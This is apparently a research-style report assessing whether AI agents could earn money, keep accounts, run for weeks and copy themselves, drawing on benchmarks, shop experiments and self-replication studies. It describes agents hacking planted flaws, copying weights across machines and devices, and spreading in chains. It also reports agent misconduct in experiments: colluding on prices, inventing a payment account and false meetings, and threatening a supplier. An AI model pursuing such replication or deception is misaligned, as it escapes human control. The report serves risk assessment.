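| Simular's Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular's own figures; Simular helped create the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI's own figure; offline subset, simulated delays |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own figures; modified tasks and grading |

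Sai had almost the same partial score as Astra but completed only 28% of the tasks, which roughly shows how much the two measures can differ. The newest full-completion score, Fable 5.1's 41.7%, is about twice the June record. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading, so part of the rise may not be real progress.

The graders also differed. A language model judges the parts of a task that a program can't check, which account for about 12% of the total score. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this, Anthropic used Opus 4.8, and *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same Qwen model as the agent under test. An independent comparison would help, but Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official ranking had not changed since 25 June.

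Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of long professional work, shows a similar gap between nearly finishing a task and finishing it. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has an average score of 77.4% but passes 45.9% of the tasks. Three other developers' models are within four points of that pass rate. Agents are quickly getting better at using computers, but the best ones still fail more than half of these long tasks.

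### What identity checks still prevent

In most countries, the law forbids banks to serve people they can't identify. Banks typically compare official documents with the person presenting them and with other records, and they may repeat the check when a customer's behaviour changes. Freelance platforms and some cloud companies also check identity. An AI agent can't pass these checks honestly, because it isn't a legal person.

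Every model failed the simulated identity check in RepliBench. It isn't clear whether this has changed, because AISI's later published scores are averages over several tasks. In the report with those scores, AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in real-world conditions.

An agent could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, but it could then trade only with the smaller set of suppliers and customers who accept it.

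### Earning money

An account is of little use to an agent that can't earn the money to pay for it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether agents can do paid work. It uses 240 real freelance projects, such as logos, floor plans, animations and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

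At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%.

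This is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, roughly one doubling every three months. The agents' setup also improved. By July each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work. The Center for AI Safety added the second agent because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. The newest jump depends on one model, since the runner-up succeeds about half as often.

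The scores are now high enough that an agent might be able to make a living from this work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. The 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. If success doesn't depend on a project's price, an agent would earn on average about $95 per attempt at a 15.8% success rate and about $248 at 41.3%. An agent that spent the full $150 each time would break even at 25%, so the leading model may have gone from losing money to making it between July and November.

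That calculation is generous. It assumes that Fable 5.2 costs no more to run than Fable 5, that the agent wins every job it applies for, and that clients keep paying human prices when anyone can buy the same AI service. A few expensive projects also raise the average. On a typical $200 job, a 41.3% success rate brings in only about $83 per attempt. On the other hand, agents rarely spent the full budget, and one that could identify its strengths could apply mainly for the work it does best, such as sound effects, logos, reports and looking up data.

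More importantly, the test leaves out most of what an account is for, such as finding clients, agreeing prices, answering complaints and collecting payments. The agent receives a brief and the files it needs, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with other people. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) made a similar point about this and two other benchmarks. They considered the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole job.

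The freelancers who supplied the projects had verified Upwork accounts and, on average, had completed 89 jobs and earned $23,364 there. A new account has no such record, and an agent that built one would lose it if the account were suspended. An agent that failed nearly six projects in ten would also collect bad reviews and refund requests. In July, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A client who opened the model might report the account.

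Agents have trouble judging whether their own work is good enough. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. An agent working alone would have to rely on this kind of judgment to decide whether each job was ready to send.

In July, agents' success rates on projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased, unlike in METR's software tasks and OSWorld 2.0. The scoring may explain some of the difference. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent fails a task if it misses one checkpoint out of 27, and longer tasks offer more chances to miss one. A client looks at the finished product, and some products that take a person many hours, such as digital art, take a model minutes. An agent could therefore earn well from large jobs while still mishandling the small chores around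 them.

Agents do less well in tests of ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried the leading models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% under Epoch's scoring guide. None of the six models in a later round, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Survival requires less than that, since plenty of freelancers make a living from work that would not get them hired at a research organisation.

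### Accounts that people hand over

An agent may not need to pass an identity check, because people increasingly let agents use their accounts. In the November 2026 post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the One Useful Thing blogger asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the blogger's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects cities were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. This doesn't show that anyone would pay for the newsletter. However, 20 minutes a month is enough time for a person to open a bank account and answer the bank's questions. Companies that have let agents run small shops have also provided the accounts.

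AISI has measured how quickly developers are building tools for this kind of delegation. It studied MCP servers, small programs that connect AI agents to outside services through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. From 27,899 public listings, it identified more than 1,000 that dealt with finance. A language model sorted these into five levels by how much they allowed an agent to do, and people checked its work. Servers in the top two levels let an agent carry out actions such as transferring assets or trading. Their share of new releases grew between December 2024 and July 2025, most sharply in the final month.

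This is good evidence that developers expect people to let agents move money, but weaker evidence that people do, because AISI counted the tools developers published without verifying that they worked as described. The count also stops in July 2025, so it is more than a year old.

In 2025, companies had not settled how to keep track of such agents. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025) reported that developers were still adding identity checks to the protocol and that many servers were slow to adopt them. Ordinary business software acts through accounts that a company sets up and manages carefully, so staff can trace what happened. An agent makes its own decisions, so it is harder to tell who was responsible for an action. If staff can't easily trace what an agent does, it could more easily keep using access that nobody meant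 it to keep.

A borrowed account, however, belongs to somebody who can close it, change the password or notice odd charges on a statement, and an agent that depends on that person isn't surviving without human help. It is more worrying if the owner stops paying attention, because the account has already passed its identity check and the agent can keep spending and earning until a card expires or the bank asks the owner to confirm something. How long that takes depends partly on the bank's rules and partly on how well the agent handles ordinary notices.

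### How much of a barrier accounts are

Delegation helps a single agent keep running much more than it helps the agent multiply. If a thousand copies share one person's account, one suspension stops all of them, and every copy adds to the activity that might trigger it. Separate accounts would each require another willing or deceived person, or a supplier that doesn't check identity. Identity checks may therefore matter more for limiting growth than for preventing an agent from running at all. In the earlier arithmetic, they reduce the average number of successors per copy.

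A single agent with a cooperative owner already faces a low barrier to using accounts and making payments, and the remaining barrier is mostly the agent's own skill. An agent that could complete 41.7% of long computer tasks in September will probably be able to manage a password and a monthly bill before long, if it can't already. An agent with no person behind it still has to pass the bank's identity checks, and rising benchmark scores don't show whether those checks will keep it out.

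Forecasters can estimate the skill part of the barrier by extending the trend in test scores, though those scores need to be treated with caution. Access to accounts and payments depends on decisions by banks, platforms and regulators, who have reasons to loosen it and reasons to tighten it. They lose business if they turn away lawful agents with paying owners, and they face fraud if they let in agents whose owners they can't trace.

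## Running for weeks without help

An agent can finish opening an account and making a first payment, but it must keep the account in order for as long as it needs the account. Most agent tests end when the agent submits a result for scoring, while an agent supporting itself has no such end point.

### How it differs from one long task

An agent can pass a test that ends when the task is done even if it misplaces files, uses up its budget and loses track of how it did the job, as long as the final result is right. An agent that keeps running has to continue each day from whatever state it left the day before, and work out for itself what needs doing next.

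Meanwhile, the agent's record outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Context windows are measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which agents manage a simulated vending machine for a year, a model writes an average of 60 to 100 million tokens per run. A model with a million-token context window could read less than 2% of that at once.

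Hazard rates describe sudden failures that end a run, but an agent can also go broke gradually through small misjudgements, none of which counts as a failure. Suppose it clears $300 a month, and each month it signs up for another $25-a-month subscription and forgets about it. After a year, the subscriptions take up the whole $300.

An agent that rents its own server also has to pay its bills whether or not it is doing anything useful. If it gets stuck for a week, it still owes the rent, whereas in a test it would lose only time.

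### How scaffolds keep an agent going

The simplest way around the reading limit is to have the agent keep notes. The scaffold gives it a file or database where it can record details such as a supplier's address or the date a bill is due, and look them up later. This works only if the agent records the right things and remembers to look. A false note can do more harm than a missing one, because the agent will later treat it as a fact it has already established.

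A scaffold can also shorten the record by having a model summarise the older part and then deleting the original. The summary keeps the gist but may drop an account number, or turn "the order should arrive on Tuesday" into "the order arrived on Tuesday". Because the model writes each new summary from the previous one, a mistake like this can persist indefinitely.

Another option is to stop the agent at set times and start a fresh copy that reads the notes. A restart can keep the agent from building on confused reasoning, but it also loses anything the agent hasn't written down. If an agent pays an invoice and restarts before it records the payment, it may pay twice.

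Finally, the scaffold can hand parts of the work to helper agents, like the subagents in the 2023 pilot, so that the main agent reads only their results. The main agent then depends on how well the helpers report what they did. A helper can also supervise, but if it runs on the same model, it may miss the same mistakes.

Ordinary software can do some of this remembering, for example with a calendar that wakes the agent when the rent is due. This is more dependable than a model checking its notes, but a programmer has to know in advance what the agent will need to remember.

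### The 2025 vending machine test

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how agents handle a long job made up of easy steps. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI systems partly by letting them run businesses. In their simulation, the main agent ran a vending machine. It looked for suppliers online, ordered stock by email, set prices and collected the takings, while a helper agent did physical jobs such as filling the machine. The main agent began with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

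The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record, but it had three kinds of storage for notes. Backlund and Petersson ran the test five times with each of nine models. One person with no knowledge of the task also played for five hours, using the same tools. The final score counted cash and unsold stock.

| Player | Average final worth | Lowest final worth | Fewest units sold in a run |
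|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money on average than the person did, but in at least one run it sold nothing. The person thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they played. That is only one player's opinion of their own skill, but it is easy to believe given how the agents failed.

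Most of the collapses began with the same mistake. A supplier would email an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the main agent would assume that the goods had arrived. When the helper agent couldn't find them, the main agent would try to solve a problem that didn't exist instead of checking again in the afternoon. In terms of error recovery, the agents detected a failure but got its cause wrong.

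In Sonnet's shortest run, this led the agent to close the business after about 18 simulated days. When the daily $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The scaffold kept prompting it to carry on, and it kept replying that the business no longer existed. The agent still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Other models failed in different ways after similar mistakes. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing out the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of using them. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before the delivery came, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over goods worth $272.50.

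Agents rarely recovered from such episodes, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It declared the business a failure at message 245, and more than 800 messages later it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It then had the helper fill the machine and made some sales.

When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the agent sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. When they raised the fee to $5, every run ended within 100 simulated days.

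### Was memory to blame?

Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that running out of memory caused the collapses. Sonnet's record filled its 30,000-token memory after an average of 51 days, and its sales stopped after 102. Two models stopped selling before their memory was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between when memory filled and when sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a 10,000-token one.

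These results are good evidence that agents didn't collapse simply because their memory had filled up. They are weaker evidence that forgetting did no harm, because a full memory keeps dropping older material, and the agent may not need a lost detail until weeks later. Notes might have helped, but Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never reread it. A larger memory would not have corrected the delivery mistake, because the agents misinterpreted an email they had received only days earlier.

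*SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), lists context retention, or how well a model keeps earlier information, among the significant obstacles to lasting self-replication. The benchmark tested eight models in a closed environment on five short tasks, such as copying a program or keeping it running after the agent had finished. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

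However, the experiment didn't measure context retention. The tasks were independent, the models kept no memory between them, and no copy had to make another copy. Raizada and colleagues argue that a long record can fill up with material that leads to worse decisions, especially when several generations of copies have to coordinate. The argument is plausible and fits the behavior of the Vending-Bench agents that kept building on their own mistaken emails, but SOCK's scores can't confirm it. The scores also reward speed and economy so heavily that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five.

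### A simulated year in 2026

Andon Labs made the second version of its test harder, using what it had learned from running real vending machines. Suppliers may overcharge or try to switch the goods, deliveries can come late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for keeping notes and setting reminders. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

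In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. These scores aren't comparable with those of 2025 because Andon Labs changed the test's length, rules and tools. Andon Labs reports that the leading models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of getting worse. In the 2025 test, every model became less active over time, especially after about 120 days.

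Judging by the published margins, sudden collapses seem to have disappeared among the leading models. Astra's margin is $1,074, or 7% of its average. If one of its five runs had ended with almost nothing, the margin would have been at least about a quarter of the average, whether Andon Labs was reporting a standard deviation or a standard error. The top ten models all have margins below 20% of their averages. Five runs are too few to rule out a collapse in, say, one run out of twenty, but in 2025 even the best model collapsed at least once in its small set of runs.

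The leaders now differ mostly in how well they run the business. According to Andon Labs, the best models are good at finding cheap stock, by negotiating persistently or switching suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's balance and far more than any other leader's. This is an estimate of what is possible, so it doesn't show that an ordinary shopkeeper would do better than the agents.

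A final balance also doesn't show why an agent succeeded or failed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, tries to address this by examining how agents perform at individual sites and over time. In a competitive version of Andon Labs' test, some agents used tactics that a careful shopkeeper would not risk. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. In the United States, a human trader who made such an agreement would risk prosecution for price-fixing.

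### Anthropic's office shop

Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones, as Anthropic found when it had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic published its account of the experiment, Project Vend, in June 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler. Claudius had note-taking tools because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

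The shop lost money, partly through mistakes that most shopkeepers would avoid. Someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of soda that cost $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without looking them up. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Claudius also didn't stick to its decisions. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic described learning and memory as substantial challenges in the trial. It's unclear whether Claudius lost track of the decision or gave in again.

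At the end of March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff, then went back to running the shop. A different false note could just as easily have prolonged the episode. Anthropic didn't know what had triggered the confusion or how Claudius had recovered.

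A later phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a reminder tool, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was instructing Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which a human shopkeeper would normally do without being told. Because Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

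Adding a supervisor worked less well. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it giving away so much. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thought the manager might have held the business back, and noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model. A third agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

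The failures that remained mostly involved people trying to cause trouble. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius then announced that another employee had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

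Journalists at the Wall Street Journal did more damage when Anthropic let them run a similar test in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The journalists were looking for weaknesses, so their results exaggerate the risk from ordinary customers. But an agent that sells to strangers for months is likely to meet somebody who tries the same thing.

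Anthropic suspects that many of these problems occur because models trained to be helpful treat customers as a friend would. If so, training a model to bargain harder might remove the main weakness, which isn't in memory or planning.

Even in the later phase, Claudius depended heavily on people to deliver goods, stock the shelves and get it out of awkward situations with customers. Anthropic also did not give it direct access to payments, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

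### A shop on the high street

Andon Labs' next trial was much more ambitious. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card to run it. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the lease, so the $100,000 can't cover the full term.

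Luna soon made mistakes that a human manager would probably have avoided. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that errors in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop.

An agent can keep notes and still fail to use them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed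 the decision and carried it out. The policy had been in Luna's memory all along, but Luna didn't look for it until somebody told it to, and an agent on its own would have nobody to do that.

The shop had also not made a profit by August. It had lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. New shops often lose money at first, so this loss alone is weak evidence of Luna's ability. But the shop wasn't obviously doing better by September, when Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summed up a visit by the news site SFGate as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

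Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by another agent, Mona, and it had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks. That is too short to show whether the café can keep paying its rent, especially since curiosity about an AI manager may bring in customers at first.

Luna's record is much worse than the simulated results from the same year would suggest. One reason may be that Luna runs on Sonnet 4.6, which was not in the top ten on Vending-Bench 2 in September. Luna's job is also harder, because it has to manage people and find out what passers-by in an expensive shopping district want to buy, while the simulated agent fills one machine. These differences make it risky to treat a steady simulated year as evidence that an agent could support itself for a year in the real world.

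Even so, Luna has help that a self-sustaining agent wouldn't have. Andon Labs holds the lease, legally employs the staff, and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages.

### Longer runs and the people behind them

In AI Village, an experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals with real accounts, agents have more room to misjudge their progress than they would running a shop, because an open-ended goal has no single number to check, such as sales. Agents can also keep working together without being asked or authorized to, as large groups did during testing in July 2026.

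Agents have done much better on long jobs when they had a clear target and a person in charge. In 2026, agents ported Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript, in eleven days with one engineer supervising. A port is a new version of an existing program, often in another programming language.

No engineer can read that much code carefully in a day, so the supervising engineer can't have checked every line. A supervisor working at that pace can still set the direction, settle questions the agents can't, and stop work that is going wrong. Andon Labs' staff did something similar when they sent Luna back to its own attendance policy. The engineer may have done little compared with the agents, but a long run can depend on a few such corrections.

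A port is also easier to check than a shop, because agents can run the same input through the original program and the new version and compare the results at every stage. Luna had nothing like this to compare against when it decided how many candles to order or when to act on a late employee. The contrast partly supports the strong version of the claim about everyday skills, because agents managed a huge piece of expert work in the same year that one of them couldn't keep a shop's rota in order. But the jobs also differed in supervision and ease of checking. A fairer comparison would have the same agents do both kinds of work for several weeks, with nobody stepping in.

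## Demonstrations of the whole copying chain

For an agent, copying itself to another computer is more like porting Bun than running Luna's shop, because it is a technical job with a definite end and the agent can check the result by messaging the new copy. Researchers at Fudan University, Palisade Research and Anthropic have each had agents attempt the whole job, whereas RepliBench tests parts of it separately. But all three groups spared their agents difficulties that an agent would meet outside a laboratory, many of which call for everyday skills.

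### Copying with permission

The easiest version of the task doesn't require the AI system to break into a machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the Fudan group gave each system login details for a simulated cloud service and told it to make a running copy of itself on the machine it received. The system had to log in, copy over its model and scaffold, install the software they needed, and start them. A trial counted as a success only if the copy responded to a tester's greeting.

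The group used only open-weight models, because an agent can't take a commercial model with it, and connected 32 of them to the same scaffold. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The best two, built on models from Mistral AI and Alibaba, succeeded in seven trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%. An Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three trials, although another passage gives a success rate of 10% for a model of about that size.

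The agents did face some ordinary obstacles, such as having to notice and find several necessary programs that the group had left off the installation list. The scaffold helped by prompting the model at every step to state what it had learned, what it still lacked, and what it would do next. Success correlated about as strongly with language scores on a public benchmark (0.71) as with coding scores (0.70). The group thinks this is because an agent has to learn from the computer's replies as well as write commands.

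OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on separate parts of the job and concluded that the risk was small. The Fudan group thought those tests had failed to bring out what the models could do. The results may also differ because Fudan's agents had an easier job. They started with valid login details, received a machine with a suitable GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models), and had at most two hours to finish.

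### Moving in was harder than breaking in

An agent copying itself onto a machine without permission first has to break in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study for Palisade Research, added that step. Each agent received one prompt and the name of a second machine, which ran a website with a planted security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take full control of the machine, move a model and scaffold onto it, and start them. A run succeeded when the new copy answered requests.

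The best success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models instead. The Qwen agents copied themselves, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, matched GPT-5.4's 33% while running on a single GPU.

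These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and completed only 15% of the 82. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, because a determined user could remove the model's tendency to refuse.

| Model | Took full control of the machine | Left a working copy on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
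| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The Claude models could already do the hacking in 2025, so all their improvement came in the later steps. Opus 4 took over the machine in all 36 runs and found the files it had to copy in 35, but copied them in only eight. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37 runs and started the model in 26, but only six of those copies answered a request. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B broke in more often than Qwen3.6-27B but left a working copy less than half as often.

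This order, with the specialist step first, looks like what the strong version of the claim about everyday skills predicts. But the planted flaws were easy, so the table doesn't show that agents would also master breaking into well-defended machines first. Installing a large model on an unfamiliar server is also specialist work.

Some of the failures were more ordinary. After breaking in, the agent using Qwen3.5-122B was supposed to start a helper to take over the copying, but in half of the runs where it broke in, it never did. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to the agent filling up its context window or to file transfers timing out, "rather than capability limits". That is reasonable if a person can restart the run with better settings, but an agent on its own needs to be able to keep track of a job and wait properly for a slow one.

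### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could repeat the process. They took machines that Qwen3.5-122B had set up and launched the copies against new targets. The second generation succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%, compared with 19% for the original. There were few successes and each generation faced a different flaw, so the decline may not mean that the copies were worse.

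In most of those runs, the researchers' own software launched each new generation. In one longer test, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada and then left it alone. It copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India, all in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment. If each copy had a 33% chance of succeeding, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, so either the run was lucky or the conditions were easier than in the main test. The test shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't give a success rate.

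Palisade's simulator of how copies might spread produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit. The number of copies doubles every 53 minutes, within the 30 to 60 minutes that a copy took in the experiments. To keep up that pace, every copy would need to keep finding machines that it can break into and that have enough GPU memory for the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Their agents didn't have to do it because the prompt named the target.

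Failed attempts would also slow the spread. If only a third of attempts succeeded, as with Qwen3.6-27B, and failures took as long as successes, the same twelve hours would produce about 50 copies instead of 13,000, even if nobody removed any.

### Copying onto cheap devices

Few machines on the internet have a large GPU, so Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at weaker hardware, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. Anthropic published their study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October.

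The researchers first tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. They split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The researchers set this up by hand, as 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) notes, so the test doesn't show that a model could install itself on these devices.

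In a second test, which measured installation, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, got another small model running on eight of nine types of hardware, but not reliably. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports a success rate of 45%, which rose to between 61% and 84% when each generation left the next one notes on what had gone wrong. Good notes could therefore make up for some of a single copy's carelessness without a better model, as long as the notes are accurate. The work was very slow, with the smaller model taking 28 to 51 hours to prepare a device and the larger one 71 to 150.

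Zhou and Freeman tested the full chain on eight simulated Android devices on an isolated network, each with an entry point that required no password. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test finished the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but couldn't use that help well.

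According to Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete this simplified chain. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Qwen3.6-27B is below that size and did copy itself in Palisade's test, which seems to conflict with this finding. But it failed two times out of three, on a machine with a powerful GPU, while Anthropic's agents had to spread across eight much weaker devices.

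In Anthropic's testing, the small models could often do the steps separately but failed to combine them. This is expected, since the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. A lack of hacking skill can't explain the failures, because the break-in was trivial. The steps were still mostly technical, though, so the result is better evidence about reliability in general than about everyday skills.

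### What the researchers supplied

| | Fudan | Palisade | Anthropic's network test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A machine provided on request | A machine named in the prompt | Eight simulated devices on an isolated network |
| Defences | None; valid login details supplied | One easy planted flaw and no further protection | None; entry without a password |
| Hardware | A target with a suitable GPU | Targets with suitable GPUs | A separate server for GLM-5.2 |
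| Money | No bills to pay | No bills to pay | No bills to pay |
| Goal | Stated in the prompt | Stated in the prompt | Set by the researchers |
| Length | At most two hours | 30 to 60 minutes per copy; under three hours for the longest chain | Limited to eight devices |

The agents didn't pay for anything in these experiments. Air and colleagues estimate that the GPU for one of the two newer Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month for each copy. An agent that rented its hardware would have to earn that much each month and keep paying on time.

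Agents that can copy themselves may also have more trouble paying for rented compute. The top three systems in the November ranking of freelance work were commercial models, whose weights outsiders don't have. An agent that can copy its own weights therefore has to run on a model that is probably worse at earning money.

The agents didn't have to keep a copy going either. A Palisade run succeeded as soon as the new copy answered a request, and a Fudan trial ended at the same point. A copy counted as a success even if it would have stopped working at the machine's next restart or update. These tests didn't cover opening accounts, answering notices, remembering a due date or looking after a server for weeks.

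### Objections and replies

One objection is that the researchers planted the weaknesses. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their websites lacked firewalls, intrusion detection and other protections that real ones would have, and that real sites rarely leave login details where theirs did. They reply that such flaws appear regularly in real software, that hacking ability is improving anyway, and that their main contribution is showing what happens after the break-in. This reply is adequate if the question is whether an agent can copy itself once it has broken into a machine, but it doesn't help estimate how far copies would spread, because that depends on how often they break in.

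Zhou and Freeman likewise call their result an upper bound on real-world success, since they made the break-in trivial. But the weakness is fairly realistic for cheap TV boxes, some of which leave the factory with the same kind of entry point open, according to Centrum.cz. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes.

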